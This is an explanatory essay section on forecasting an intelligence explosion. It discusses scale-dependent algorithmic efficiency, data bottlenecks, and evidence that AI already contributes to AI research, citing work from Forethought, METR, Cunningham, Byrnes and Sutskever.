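Estimated efficiency gains could depend heavily on how much compute a developer uses. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. From 2017 to 2025, the gain over an LSTM reached 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew at the historical rate, but only 155-fold for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers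 with growing compute and about every 13 months for those at fixed compute.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it. It concedes that if holding training compute constant halved the pace of progress, r would also halve, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving the estimates of r from computer vision and language models gives about 0.6 and 0.95, both below the threshold for an explosion.

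Neither of the two recent papers answers this objection. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the gains don't depend on scale, and Tadepalli leaves training compute out of the model.

There may be ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers might find methods that give large gains at existing scales, though Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. Improvements in data may depend less on scale, and AI could help make them, for example by building practice environments for reinforcement learning. Ho also observes that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is difficult to explain by scale alone. But gains from better data may also depend on scale. Forethought's notes on scale-dependence cite a paper that found that filtering text helps small training runs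 and eventually hurts very large ones.

The same notes contain a less obvious argument for an explosion. If each level of compute makes new methods possible, past progress is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at the next level. There might be far more to discover in an explosion that began when training runs used 10³² FLOP than in one that began at 10²⁷. This seems a better reason to be uncertain than to expect fast progress, because the next level could also have fewer methods to find.

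Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, but that the bottleneck isn't strong enough to rule one out. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

### What AI already does in AI research

AI systems already contribute to this research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

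Cunningham and colleagues cite evaluations from Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but solved few complex debugging problems. In another Anthropic comparison, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

Little of this evidence directly measures improvements in training methods. OpenAI's figure shows how much the company uses AI to write code, but not what the code achieves. The optimisation tests come closer, but their problems differ from those that arise in training a real language model. METR's study of Anthropic measured how fast the finished models improved, and data, post-training and quicker engineering could all have contributed. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is more direct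 evidence, though it came from faster code.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that measurement is also getting harder because tests are barely keeping pace with the models.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as code that makes models run faster, and less with new architectures, which may need large training runs to test. This uneven help could produce a growth spurt that then stalls. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only to 50.5% of its original level, so training as a whole becomes just under twice as efficient, and further work on the improved process achieves almost nothing.

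### Whether forecasts need a new method

These models include the compute that a change saves, whether the change is a better learning rate or a new theory, but have no term for mathematical novelty. The forecasts therefore require the savings to continue but don't require new mathematics. People disagree about whether improvements to current methods can produce these savings.

Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to many small changes. On this view, developers can keep combining modest inventions with more compute, and the historical rate is a reasonable guide to the next few years. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, most of the gain came from two changes, so future progress may depend on finding new architectures. Those architectures might not need new mathematics, since the transformer arranged existing operations in a new way.

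In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes argued that large language models will not become fully general and that a different learning method, closer to the brain's, will. He expects this method to need surprisingly little compute, and perhaps no more than 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superhuman. If he is right, how fast language models improve is almost no help in predicting when superhuman AI will arrive, and a small group could build it first.

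Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that today's models generalise much worse than people do and that scaling alone would not fix this. He described the field as returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

The two sides predict different things about learning from little data. If small gains are enough, language models should keep getting better at long, unfamiliar tasks as developers add compute and training environments, even if the models still need far more examples than a person. If a new method is necessary, progress should slow wherever data is scarce, then jump when somebody finds a method that can learn a job from about as much experience as a human trainee gets.

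The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against an early stall, because it came from language models. It is weaker evidence on whether scarce data will slow progress, because METR mostly looked at tasks with clear answers, and developers can generate plenty of training data for those.

Forethought's article on data bottlenecks combines the two views. It agrees that current methods need too much data to automate the whole economy, but predicts that AI trained with them will become good enough at research to invent a more efficient learning method. If that method needed new mathematics, AI might be able to supply it too. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results by AI systems, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Byrnes would reject the prediction that AI will invent the learning method, because he doubts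 that language models can invent a new field of knowledge without human guidance.
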